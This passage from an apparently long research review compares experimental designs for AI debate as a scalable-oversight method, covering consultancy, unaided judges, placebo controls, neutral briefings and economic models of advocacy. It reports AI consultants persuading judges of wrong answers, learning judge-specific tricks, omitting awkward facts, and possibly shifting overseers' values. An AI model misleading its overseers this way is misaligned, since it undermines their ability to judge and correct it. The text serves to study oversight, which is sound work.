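His prediction remains largely untested, because later experimenters have mostly used the term more loosely. *Confirmation bias* notes that they let the AI choose its answer but don't necessarily train it to be convincing, which Roger considered essential to a strong baseline. Even against this weaker version, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage for open debate, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains on three of five pairs of models.

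### Both sides without a rebuttal

In debate, unlike in assigned consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, can compare the cases directly and sees each debater respond to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these differences by adding two intermediate conditions.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for one answer and gives a credence, then separately reads a case for the other answer and gives a second credence. The researchers average the two. A judge might give a carbon tax a credence of 80% after reading the case for it and 40% after reading the case against it, for an average of 60%. If the judge is too easily impressed by what it reads, the two errors are in opposite directions and tend to cancel out. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together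 and gives one credence, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. In debate, each debater reads the other's opening speech before writing a second speech.

Arnesen and colleagues tested these on 433 questions about short stories that the judge could not see. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. At first, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They then trained the judge on earlier verdicts by human judges to make it less gullible, which also made consultancy a stronger baseline. The table gives the judge's accuracy, overall and for two groups of questions. A question counts as easier if an early version of the debate model picked the right answer when asked to choose a side to defend.

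| Condition | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat assigned consultancy by 9 points. Averaging over cases for both answers accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the cases together accounts for another 3. Everything else about debate, including rebuttal, accounts for the remaining 2.

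Rebuttal may not explain the remaining gap either. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, as after longer ones. A one-round debate looks exactly like double consultancy to the judge, but the speeches come from models that were trained differently. In the second half of training, judges were generally more accurate with the debate models' speeches. So at least part of the remaining gap seems to come from what the models learn when they expect an opponent.

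By the end of training, the debaters were quoting 96% more words from the stories than at the start, while the consultants were quoting 70% fewer, though the fall was barely statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported speech looks worse beside one with good evidence, so debaters learn to provide some. The consultants also learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they had trained with. When another model, GPT-4o, judged the speeches, the debaters who had persuaded the original judge most often nearly always did best again. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

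Rebuttal may still help judges. Debate was only 0.3 points better than double consultancy on the easier questions, but 3.7 points better on the harder ones. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttal caused that difference, and their debaters were small models that may have been poor at finding flaws. In the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges rated human debaters higher than GPT-4 at engaging with an opponent's arguments, 2.5 against 1.6 on a five-point scale. That experiment didn't test double consultancy with the human experts, so we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap came from their rebuttals.

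*Confirmation bias* recruited 192 people online as judges and gave each of them four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could question a consultant, an AI model that had its own answer and was right three times out of four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

Those who had read both sides ended up 73% accurate, against 69% for the others. The study found no significant benefit overall, and neither group beat the model's own 75%. But reading both sides did make people less deferential. Talking to the model roughly tripled the odds they gave its answer, compared with about a fivefold increase for the others. Those who had read both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. But their credences were less accurate overall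 by the Brier score, a measure of squared error. The researchers point out that confident deference works well when the model is right 75% of the time.

This fits the pattern in the human consultancies. Hearing the other side helps most when the advocate is wrong and may hurt when the advocate is right, so the overall benefit depends on how often the advocate is wrong.

### Scoring the advocate instead of the judge

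Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. In a method they call OpenTrust, an AI chooses any answer and the judge always believes it. In their tests on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would beat many serious methods on accuracy, but it would do nothing to stop a less honest model.

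Instead they use the difference between log credences, which they call the agent score difference:

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᵤ

where *p*ₜ is the judge's credence in the right answer when an AI argues for it, and *p*ᵤ the credence in the wrong answer when an AI argues for that. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge gives a credence of 1 in both cases and the AI gains nothing from honesty.

In their experiments they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which turns the score into 2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᵤ). If *m* is the judge's average credence in the right answer when a coin toss assigns the sides, then

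2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᵤ) = 4*m* − 2

So when a coin toss decides which side the AI argues, this score ranks methods exactly as the judge's average credence does. The rankings diverge when the AI picks its own side, as in OpenTrust. This is a good reason to keep the coin toss or to score both sides separately, because researchers can then see how a method performs with honest and dishonest advocates without guessing how often future AIs will be dishonest.

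Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on its format, which corresponds to an average credence in the right answer of 84% to 86%. A single written argument scored 1.23, or 81%. Consultancy in which the judge could ask questions scored 0.28 to 0.37, or 57% to 59%.

They conclude that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But they gave the consultants different instructions from the AIs writing a single argument. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. That could explain some of the difference. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

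### What is left on a question of value

Suppose a typical member of the carbon tax panel would end up with these credences in "yes" under different conditions. The numbers are invented.

| What the panel member reads | Credence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the tax | 70% |
| A consultant arguing against the tax | 40% |
| Both consultants' cases together | 52% |
| A debate | 60% |

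Debate's lead in the short-story experiment came from the half of the consultancies in which judges heard only the case for a false answer. On the tax question, nobody can label either consultant as the wrong one. A consultant arguing for "no" can make its case without saying anything false, for example by pointing out that people in the countryside have to drive. It may still make false claims about the bill, or defend a conclusion that the panel member would reject if she knew more, but assigning sides by coin toss no longer guarantees that half the advocates are wrong.

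This weakens Roger's objection to assigned consultancy. An AI's choice of side can be evidence about the answer to a factual question, but on a value question it may reflect only the values the AI picked up in training. If an open consultant favors the tax, every panel member hears only the case for it, and a comparison with debate mixes the effect of hearing one side with the effect of the AI's own leaning. Assigning sides by coin toss gives both sides equal time across the panel, which makes assigned consultancy the cleaner baseline here.

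Hearing both sides can still improve judges' answers without changing their average credence. In assigned consultancy, the panel member's credence is 70% or 40% depending on the coin, which averages 55%. Ensembled consultancy also gives 55%, because it averages the same two credences. The two conditions always have the same average credence if judges respond to each case in the same way. Arnesen and colleagues gained 4 points from ensembling because they averaged the credences before picking an answer. Researchers who compare only average credences on the tax will not see this gain.

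Hearing both sides does help the panel member herself, because her verdict no longer depends on a coin toss unrelated to the merits of the tax, as it does with a single consultant. That is an improvement by almost any standard of good oversight, though she could still consistently reach the wrong verdict.

We can also still measure the effect of reading the two cases together, which in the table moves the panel member from an average of 55% to 52%. The short-story experiments suggest that direct comparison helps judges pick the better-supported answer, but the support in those experiments was quotations from a text. It is less clear what it would mean for a panel member to compare a claim about rural drivers with a claim about people not yet born, and we can't tell from a 3-point shift whether she did it well.

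To isolate the effect of rebuttal, researchers should compare debate with double consultancy. Here the debate moved her another 8 points toward the tax, and rebuttal explains that shift if the same AIs with the same training wrote all the speeches. Without an answer key, researchers have to judge the shift by what the rebuttals contained. If one showed that a second bill returns the money to households, part of the shift rests on a fact anyone can check. A rebuttal might instead have persuaded her to treat the whole question as one of duty to future generations, which nobody can check in the same way. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might talk a judge into a framing that leads her to an answer against her own interests.

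They also caution that their judges began with no strong opinions, and that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues. A panel member who has argued about fuel prices for years won't start at 50%. A consultant who agrees with her may only confirm what she thinks, and one who disagrees may just annoy her. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with COVID-19 claims, where consultants often reinforced the beliefs of judges they agreed with and often met resistance from judges they disagreed with. If that happens with the tax, the gap between debate and consultancy will partly reflect the panel members' prior opinions.

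On the tax, researchers can use the agent score difference to compare how well an AI does by arguing for "yes" and for "no", although it can't show here whether a method rewards honesty. The consultant for the tax leaves the panel member 70% confident in "yes", and the consultant against it leaves her 60% confident in "no". The difference is log 0.7 − log 0.6, or about 0.15. For the debate, it is log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. Both methods would train an AI to recommend the tax, and debate would do so more strongly. If the two differences had opposite signs, developers would get opposite advice on the tax depending on the method they trained with, so researchers would know that the choice of method mattered even if no one could yet say which advice was better.

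## What does a judge who hears no arguments tell us?

Unaided judgment shows whether listening to the AIs did the judge any good. Comparing debate with consultancy can't show that, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can leave judges worse off than if nobody had spoken to them. If each name below stands for the judges' accuracy in that condition, then

debate − consultancy = (debate − unaided) + (unaided − consultancy)

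Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on their own, 60% after consultancy and 70% after a debate. Debate leads consultancy by 10 points, but only because consultancy made the judges less accurate. The developers would have got the same accuracy by asking the judges without a debate.

High scores are also hard to interpret without this condition. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In the first pilot, they were right in all ten consultancies and in eight of the ten debates. The researchers attributed this to the AI models arguing badly for wrong answers. But one judge reported working through the computation alone, step by step. Without an unaided condition, we can't tell how many of the others could have done the same.

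### Short debates that did not help

Early experiments compared human judgment with and without arguments, and found no benefit from the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus when a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and a 50-cent bonus for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

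The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. In one condition, they could only skim the story. In another, they also saw the quotations the writers had picked for each answer, and in a third, they saw the quotations and the arguments. Workers rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question twice.

Quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. Without the quotations-only condition, a researcher would have credited debate with a 3.7-point gain that quotations could produce on their own. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and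 ignored them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the team suspected that judges needed rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments. Its 16 carefully selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the counterarguments. These differences were not statistically significant.

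In both experiments, the unaided judges saw no arguments but could still look at the story. This gave them something better to rely on than an advocate who might be lying.

### A floor and a ceiling

Later experimenters, including Michael and colleagues, hid the story from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did the same, but also measured the accuracy of naive judges, who saw only the question and two possible answers, as a floor, and of expert judges, who read the whole story, as a ceiling. The remaining judges read arguments from GPT-4 Turbo, acting as debater or consultant. It wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. The table gives the accuracy of human judges and of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge.

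| What the judge saw | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

With a floor and a ceiling, researchers can work out how much of the judge's disadvantage a method removes:

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the AI judge, debate recovers about 62% of the gap and consultancy about 13%. The share for human judges is less certain because Khan and colleagues took the 89% ceiling from earlier readers of a similar set of questions and expected the true ceiling to be higher. Debate recovers 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

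The human floor is uncertain too, because it comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, run after the main test of 47 questions had begun. If the wording of one of the 24 gave the answer away, so that 90% of people got it right instead of 50%, the floor would rise by nearly 2 points. The AI judge's floor of 48% is more informative. It is no better than a coin toss, so the judge probably hadn't learned the answers in training.

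Human judges scored 18 points higher with consultancy than with no arguments, even though a coin toss decided which side the consultant argued. Debate added only another 10 points. Judges cannot read the story themselves, but even a dishonest consultant has to quote from it, and they can learn something from the quotations.

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters. Debaters that won more often led to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. By contrast, judges were less accurate when their consultants were more persuasive.

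### Nine tasks and four AI judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains would hold when the debaters' advantage was skill instead of access to a text. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. The other six hid nothing from the judges. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 made all the arguments in the main tests. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

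Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. It compared much less favorably with the same judge answering alone, as the table shows for the eight tasks without images.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better (p = 0.037) |
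| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | better | worse |

Debate made no clear difference on the image task either. Judges did better when they could read the hidden article themselves than when they had a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions. They also read 12 debates on logic problems that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

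They also tested cases where the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In open debate, where a second AI argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some right ones. On the tasks with hidden articles, open consultancy did better overall.

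If a stronger AI picks the answer, a judge can learn something from the answer alone. *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) therefore included a condition in which the judge saw the stronger model's answers but none of its speeches. In nearly every comparison on programming tasks and visual puzzles, these judges did at least as well as those who read debates or consultancies. Any advantage over a judge working entirely alone came from seeing the answers. In one set of programming tests, debates changed 21% of the verdicts that judges gave from the answers alone, and 76% of those changes made accuracy worse.

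Three months later, the same two researchers and a colleague reported better results with stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their setup, one AI proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate helped when the critic recognized wrong answers better than the unaided judge did, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs of models that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. One of those judges also checked answers itself less often when a critic was involved, doing so in 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67% to 82% in consultancies. Researchers can therefore predict whether debate is worth running by comparing the critic with an unaided judge on questions with known answers.

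### Finding evidence or weighing it

A judge who can't see the story is right close to 50% of the time, and almost any relevant sentence from it will help. Part of debate's advantage over hearing no arguments in these experiments therefore comes from retrieving evidence. The debaters find the relevant passages in a long text, and the judge might have done just as well with those passages alone.

Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater on the wrong side more than the one on the right side. Kenton and colleagues took this to suggest that the verified quotations contributed more than the arguments. They doubted that people supervising a much more capable AI would have such a reliable way to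 check its evidence.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge, using GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten sets of questions. Debate beat the best non-debate method on only one set. They point out that such a judge can ignore the debate and use its own knowledge, whereas a judge who can't see the story has to rely on the debaters.

Retrieval can still be valuable. Few members of an advisory panel will read every bill that bears on a carbon tax, so a debater who finds the clause returning the money to households helps them. But a search tool might find the same clause more cheaply and without an advocate's slant. To learn what debate adds beyond retrieval, researchers should compare it with a condition in which judges get the same extracts but no arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did in their single-turn experiment.

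Extracts help less when the dispute is about values. The panel member can read the whole bill and still not know how much people today should pay to benefit people not yet born. Nothing is hidden from her on that part of the question, so the discouraging results obtained without hidden articles are the closer comparison.

### Asking the same judge twice or asking someone else

Researchers can measure unaided judgment by asking judges for their answers before the debate as well as after it, or by asking a separate group who never see one. Asking the same people twice lets researchers count how many change their answers, as Rahman and colleagues did with people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus. Among those who started with the right answer to a question, about 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate and 36% after consultancy.

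Asking the same people twice is also more precise than comparing two groups. Suppose 100 panel members answer before and after a debate, and 14 switch to "yes" while 6 switch to "no". Support rises by 8 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If we instead compared two separate groups of 100, one 40% in favor without a debate and the other 48% in favor after one, the difference would also be 8 points, but with a standard error of 7 points.

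However, the first answer can affect the second. A panel member who has just written "no" may feel committed to it and look for reasons in the debate to keep it, which would make the debate seem weaker than it would be for someone who had not yet answered. Or she may take the repeated question as a hint to change her mind, which would make the debate seem stronger. Using separate groups avoids both problems, provided that people are assigned at random and both groups answer the same questions. The human floor in Khan and colleagues' experiment did not meet the second condition.

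Researchers can test the same AI judge with and without a debate, and it won't have an earlier answer to defend. They can ask the model a question without any arguments, then show it the debate in a fresh session in which it has no memory of having answered. Kenton and colleagues' comparison works this way.

Under either design, a judge who is already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points, and high accuracy after a debate may just reflect what judges already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* addresses this by recording each judge's first answer and aiming for a group in which about half start with the correct general belief. People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who talked to a consultant went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

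The debate and consultancy groups started almost 10 points apart, which complicates the comparison. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed again at random, the debate group would have been expected to rise to 50%, and the consultancy group would have barely moved. Random guessing could account for up to about half of debate's 16-point gain. Most people probably didn't guess again, but none of the study's five human experiments asked people twice without an argument or discussion in between, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed anyway.

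### Why a placebo condition is needed

Besides hearing arguments, a judge in a debate gets time to think, gets a hint that the researchers expect her to reconsider, and often has to answer the same question again at the end. Any of these could change her verdict.

In one version of their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid judges in a way that encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of correct answers rose from 60.6% at the first judgment to 64.7% at the second, after judges had read the counterarguments. But it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on questions where judges saw no arguments, so nearly all of the gain came from something other than rebuttal, perhaps extra quotations or a second look.

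In a placebo condition, judges spend as long on an unrelated subject as other judges spend on the debate. A panel member might give her verdict on the carbon tax, talk to an AI about garden birds for ten minutes and then give her verdict again. If people in this condition also move toward supporting the tax, researchers should subtract that shift from the one they measure after the debate. Some experiments on policy opinions have included such conversations.

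Talking about birds won't make anyone think harder about the tax, though, and a debate might work mainly by making people stop and think. A second control could ask panel members to spend the ten minutes writing down their own reasons on both sides. Suppose 40% favor the tax at first, 44% after the conversation about birds, 50% after writing and 60% after a debate. Support is then 16 points higher after the debate than after the conversation about birds, which is the effect of engaging with the question through a debate. It is 10 points higher than after writing, which is what the AIs added to what people could have worked out for themselves.

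Reflection may matter more for questions about values than it did for questions about the stories. In the single-turn experiment, workers spent about as long on a question with arguments as without them, and those who took longer were no more accurate. They hadn't read the stories, so thinking harder couldn't tell them what happened. A judge who thinks harder about fairness can learn something new, because answering such a question largely means consulting one's own convictions.

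### When the unaided verdict is not a guess

When a question is about a story the judge can't read, the unaided verdict is close to a guess, and the judge has no reason to keep it after seeing evidence. A panel member who says "no" to the carbon tax before hearing any arguments might also be guessing, or she might have thought about it for years and concluded that it is unfair to make people in the countryside pay first.

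In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a judge who hears no arguments sets the floor for accuracy because the judge lacks the text that contains the answer. Giving the judge that text sets the ceiling. Nobody can give the panel member a text that settles what is fair, so there is no floor or ceiling, and we can't calculate what share of the gap between them the arguments recover. A verdict that differs from the unaided one also isn't necessarily better.

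Researchers can't tell from a judge's credence alone whether she is guessing. Two panel members could both put "yes" at 40%, one because she knows nothing about the bill and the other because she has weighed serious reasons on both sides. To find out, researchers can ask judges to explain their answers, or ask the same question again a week later. Guesses should change more over that week than considered views, although prejudices can also be very stable.

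If she has thought her view through, anyone who counts a change in it as an improvement needs to say why. One good reason would be that she objected to the cost for households and then learned that a second bill gives the money back. Another might be that she supports a similar charge on landfill waste and, when a debater asked, could find no relevant difference between the two. Finding the debate convincing isn't enough. She is on the panel partly to supply the values that the AI's advice should serve. If AI debaters can change those values without giving her a good reason, the systems under supervision are helping to set the standard for judging them.

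This doesn't make her first verdict authoritative, since it may come from a newspaper campaign or from what her neighbors think. If every change to that verdict counted as damage, the best oversight would be to tell judges nothing. By Irving and Askell's standard, her first verdict is evidence of what she would conclude if well informed, and it is better evidence the more she already knows about the tax.

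## What does a neutral briefing control for, and how have neutral presenters compared with advocates?

Researchers can compare a debate with a neutral briefing to estimate how much the contest between advocates changes people's judgments beyond the effect of the information. Suppose a typical member of the carbon tax panel starts with a credence of 40% in "yes", and would end at 50% after reading a briefing or at 60% after a debate. If the briefing and the debate contain the same information, the information accounts for 10 points of the change after a debate and the contest accounts for the other 10. Comparing the debate with unaided judgment gives only the 20-point total.

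Researchers who also run double consultancy can divide the effect of the contest further:

debate − briefing = (debate − double consultancy) + (double consultancy − briefing)

The first difference is the effect of rebuttal. It was 8 points in the earlier example, where the two partisan cases left her at 52%. The second difference is the effect of reading two partisan cases instead of one neutral account, which is 2 points here.

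### Matching the information

The subtraction works only if the briefing and the debate contain the same information. A writer who works from the bill and the published research, without seeing the debate, may miss the second bill, which returns the revenue to households. A debater who badly needs a reply may find that bill while looking for one. The 10-point difference would then reflect the extra information the debaters found as well as how they argued about it.

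Alternatively, the writer could work from the debate transcript and restate its claims without the back-and-forth argument. The briefing and the debate then contain the same information, but the briefing relies on the debaters' research, so the debate can look useless next to a briefing made from it. Researchers with the resources to test both this kind of briefing and the other kind learn more than they would from either alone. Comparing the two briefings shows how much the facts that the debaters found affect the verdict. Comparing the transcript-based briefing with the debate shows the effect of adversarial argument when the facts are the same.

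### Writing a briefing and vouching for its balance

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI influence. These group discussions rely on balanced materials vetted beforehand. An advocate would be a poor choice to write them. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that playing an adversarial role skews how people in the legal system see their case, including how they interpret the evidence. Someone who has just argued for the carbon tax might write a slanted page even while trying hard to be fair.

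A simple check is to ask a committed supporter and a committed opponent of the tax what is missing from the draft or unfair in it. Each will notice an omission that hurts their own side, but neither has much reason to mention that the draft leaves out a fact that embarrasses both, such as an exemption for airlines that both parties voted for.

A balanced briefing can change average opinion because facts sometimes favor one side, so whether opinion shifts is not a reliable test of balance. A panel that learns about the second bill may become more favorable to the tax even if the briefing describes the bill fairly.

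Equal space can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose that of ten studies on how such a tax affects rural employment, eight found almost no effect and two found a fall. A briefing with one paragraph for each finding would leave the panel member thinking that researchers are evenly split. Giving the eight studies four times as much space would avoid this, but only if the studies are equally good, and a writer who judges their quality has begun to answer the panel member's question for her. A reasonable compromise is to explain both findings at equal length and state how many studies support each.

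The values part of the question has no studies to count, so a writer needs another way to decide how much space to give the view that people today owe little to people not yet born. The writer could go by public opinion, go by what philosophers think, or give every view the same number of words, but none of these rules is neutral.

Debaters normally get equal word limits. If researchers compare such a debate with a briefing that allots space by weight of evidence, they measure the effect of how space is divided as well as that of the contest between debaters. For a controlled comparison, the briefing should divide space the same way as the debate, even if another rule would make a better briefing.

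Whether an AI may write the briefing depends on what the briefing is for. If researchers only need it as a control, trusted people can write and check a few dozen pages. If they are considering briefings as a way to supervise AI, the writer will usually be the kind of system the judge doesn't trust. Such a system is in effect a consultant that doesn't reveal its side. A panel member who hears an open advocate for the tax knows to ask what the other side would say, but she gets no such warning from a page labeled neutral that omits the second bill. Developers could have another AI look for slant and omissions, but if the first AI can reply, the process is essentially a debate.

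### Why two partisans might find more than one investigator

Even an honest writer may not look very hard for information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue on economic grounds in *Advocates* that two partisans are easier to motivate to gather information than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate this argument in a short model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

In the example, a decision maker can introduce a carbon tax, cut the existing duty on fuel or leave things as they are. There may be a good reason for the tax and, independently, a good reason for the cut. If she has found only one, she should act on it. If she has found both, they cancel out, so she should leave things as they are, as she should if she has found neither. Looking for each reason takes an investigator effort *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The decision maker can't write an enforceable contract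 that pays for effort or evidence, because she couldn't prove to a third party what the investigator did or found. She can only tie pay to her decision.

Suppose she hires one investigator to look for both reasons and pays him *w* whenever she departs from the status quo. If he has a reason for the tax, then finding a reason for the cut would cancel it and cost him his payment. From his point of view, two conflicting findings are worth no more than none. Looking for both reasons brings him 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* on average, while looking for one brings *xw* − *K*. He therefore does the whole job only if *x* is below one half and

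*w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

If *x* is one half or more, no payment is large enough. Paying him for the status quo as well doesn't help, since he could earn that money by doing nothing.

She could instead hire two advocates, each looking for one reason, and pay each only if she adopts his side. Each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so a payment of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] exactly covers his effort on average. Neither has to undermine his own earlier work. If a search costs a day's pay and succeeds a quarter of the time, the two advocates together cost two days' pay on average, and the single investigator costs three. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the advocates still cost two days' pay, but the investigator costs six.

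The argument applies to AI only if developers reward the systems in the same way. Debaters trained on the judge's verdict are rewarded this way, but developers could reward a briefing writer for every relevant consideration that a separate checker finds in the text. If they can reward information directly, they don't need advocates to get it.

The model also assumes that investigators can't forge or hide evidence, whereas an AI can leave out an awkward fact it finds. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which the parties can conceal what they know. In that model, a decision maker who doesn't suspect that silence hides something is more likely to get the information when the parties' interests conflict. This supports using opponents for a reason unrelated to effort.

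Another limit is that an ordinary AI debate has two answers and no status quo between them. The investigator's problem arises because conflicting findings leave the status quo in place, and he is then paid nothing. A judge who reports credences does have something like a status quo, since she can stay at 50%.

Beniers and colleagues consider advocates who search over two periods. Suppose the advocate for the tax finds a good reason in the first. His opponent can then at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and if that pays nothing, he stops looking. The decision maker has to reward the status quo to keep him searching, but then advocates can sometimes earn money without working. If one advocate searches first and the other second, the decision maker can set the second one's pay after seeing what the first found. This is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each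 search.

Something similar could happen in AI debate. A debater rewarded only for winning has little reason to keep looking for evidence after the opponent has produced a nearly decisive fact. If developers instead base the reward on the judge's credence, the debater still gains by lowering her credence in the opponent's answer from 90% to 70%, so the judge hears the remaining objections.

### What a contest does to the evidence

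Opponents who find more evidence may still show the judge an unrepresentative sample of it. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a court that relies on each party's most favorable piece of evidence. It compares this court with an idealized inquisitor, a neutral official who gathers the evidence and takes the average.

If seven studies put the yearly cost of the tax to a rural household at $90, $100, $100, $110, $120, $130 and $400, the tax's supporter will cite the $90 study and its opponent the $400 study. A panel member who splits the difference arrives at $245, while the average of all seven is $150. Her estimate is too high because one study is far from the rest. If the estimates were spread evenly across a range, the midpoint of the extremes would be a better guide to the center than the average. The parties may also know things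 that a neutral investigator doesn't. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither advocacy nor neutral investigation dominates the other.

In a later model by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), the parties offer competing interpretations of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. When the court can't perfectly tell which interpretation fits better, its decisions are biased toward the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. A contest over a lopsided question may therefore help the weaker side, even if that side gets no more than its fair share of time.

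Rebuttal can also do harm. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) models two opposed parties who gather information and choose what to disclose. Decisions get worse if each party can also cross-examine the other to suggest that it is withholding something, partly because both become less likely to gather information. AI debaters who can win by casting doubt on each other might likewise put less work into finding facts.

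Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* is more favorable to advocates. In its model, an arbitrator who hears both parties does strictly better than one who investigates alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. A judge can learn from an advocate's silence in a way that she can't from a neutral writer's. If the advocate for the tax never mentions rural drivers, the panel member may suspect there was nothing reassuring to say, whereas a neutral writer who leaves them out may just have run out of room.

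People may not draw such inferences, though. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) looked at cases in which the proceedings had failed to bring out the decisive facts. Their decision makers didn't reason as Shin had supposed, but those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally. If judges of AI debates behave similarly, some credences near 50% will come from splitting the difference rather than from careful weighing.

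In an early experiment on courtroom procedure, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) examined whether the mix of facts available to the two sides affects how people search for evidence and pass it on. They controlled how much of the information their subjects acquired was favorable. Advocates who came across mostly unfavorable facts searched harder, so the decision maker saw a more even mixture than really existed. This helps if the early facts were unrepresentative, but otherwise it distorts the evidence. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported that hearing from two advocates counteracts a decision maker's existing bias, which is encouraging for questions like the carbon tax, on which few judges start without an opinion.

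Experimental subjects given a choice also invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whatever system they are used to at home, according to *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003). A panel member's satisfaction with a debate is therefore weak evidence that it served her better than a briefing would have, because she might have preferred the debate anyway.

### Challenging the experts in business strategy

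A trial usually depends on facts that somebody could in principle establish. Management researchers have compared advocates with unchallenged experts on strategy questions, which are closer to questions with no answer key. They have mostly studied two techniques, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate attacks a proposed plan without offering another, while dialectical inquiry sets the plan against a second one based on opposing assumptions. AI debate resembles dialectical inquiry, while an AI critic that checks another AI's proposal is more like a devil's advocate.

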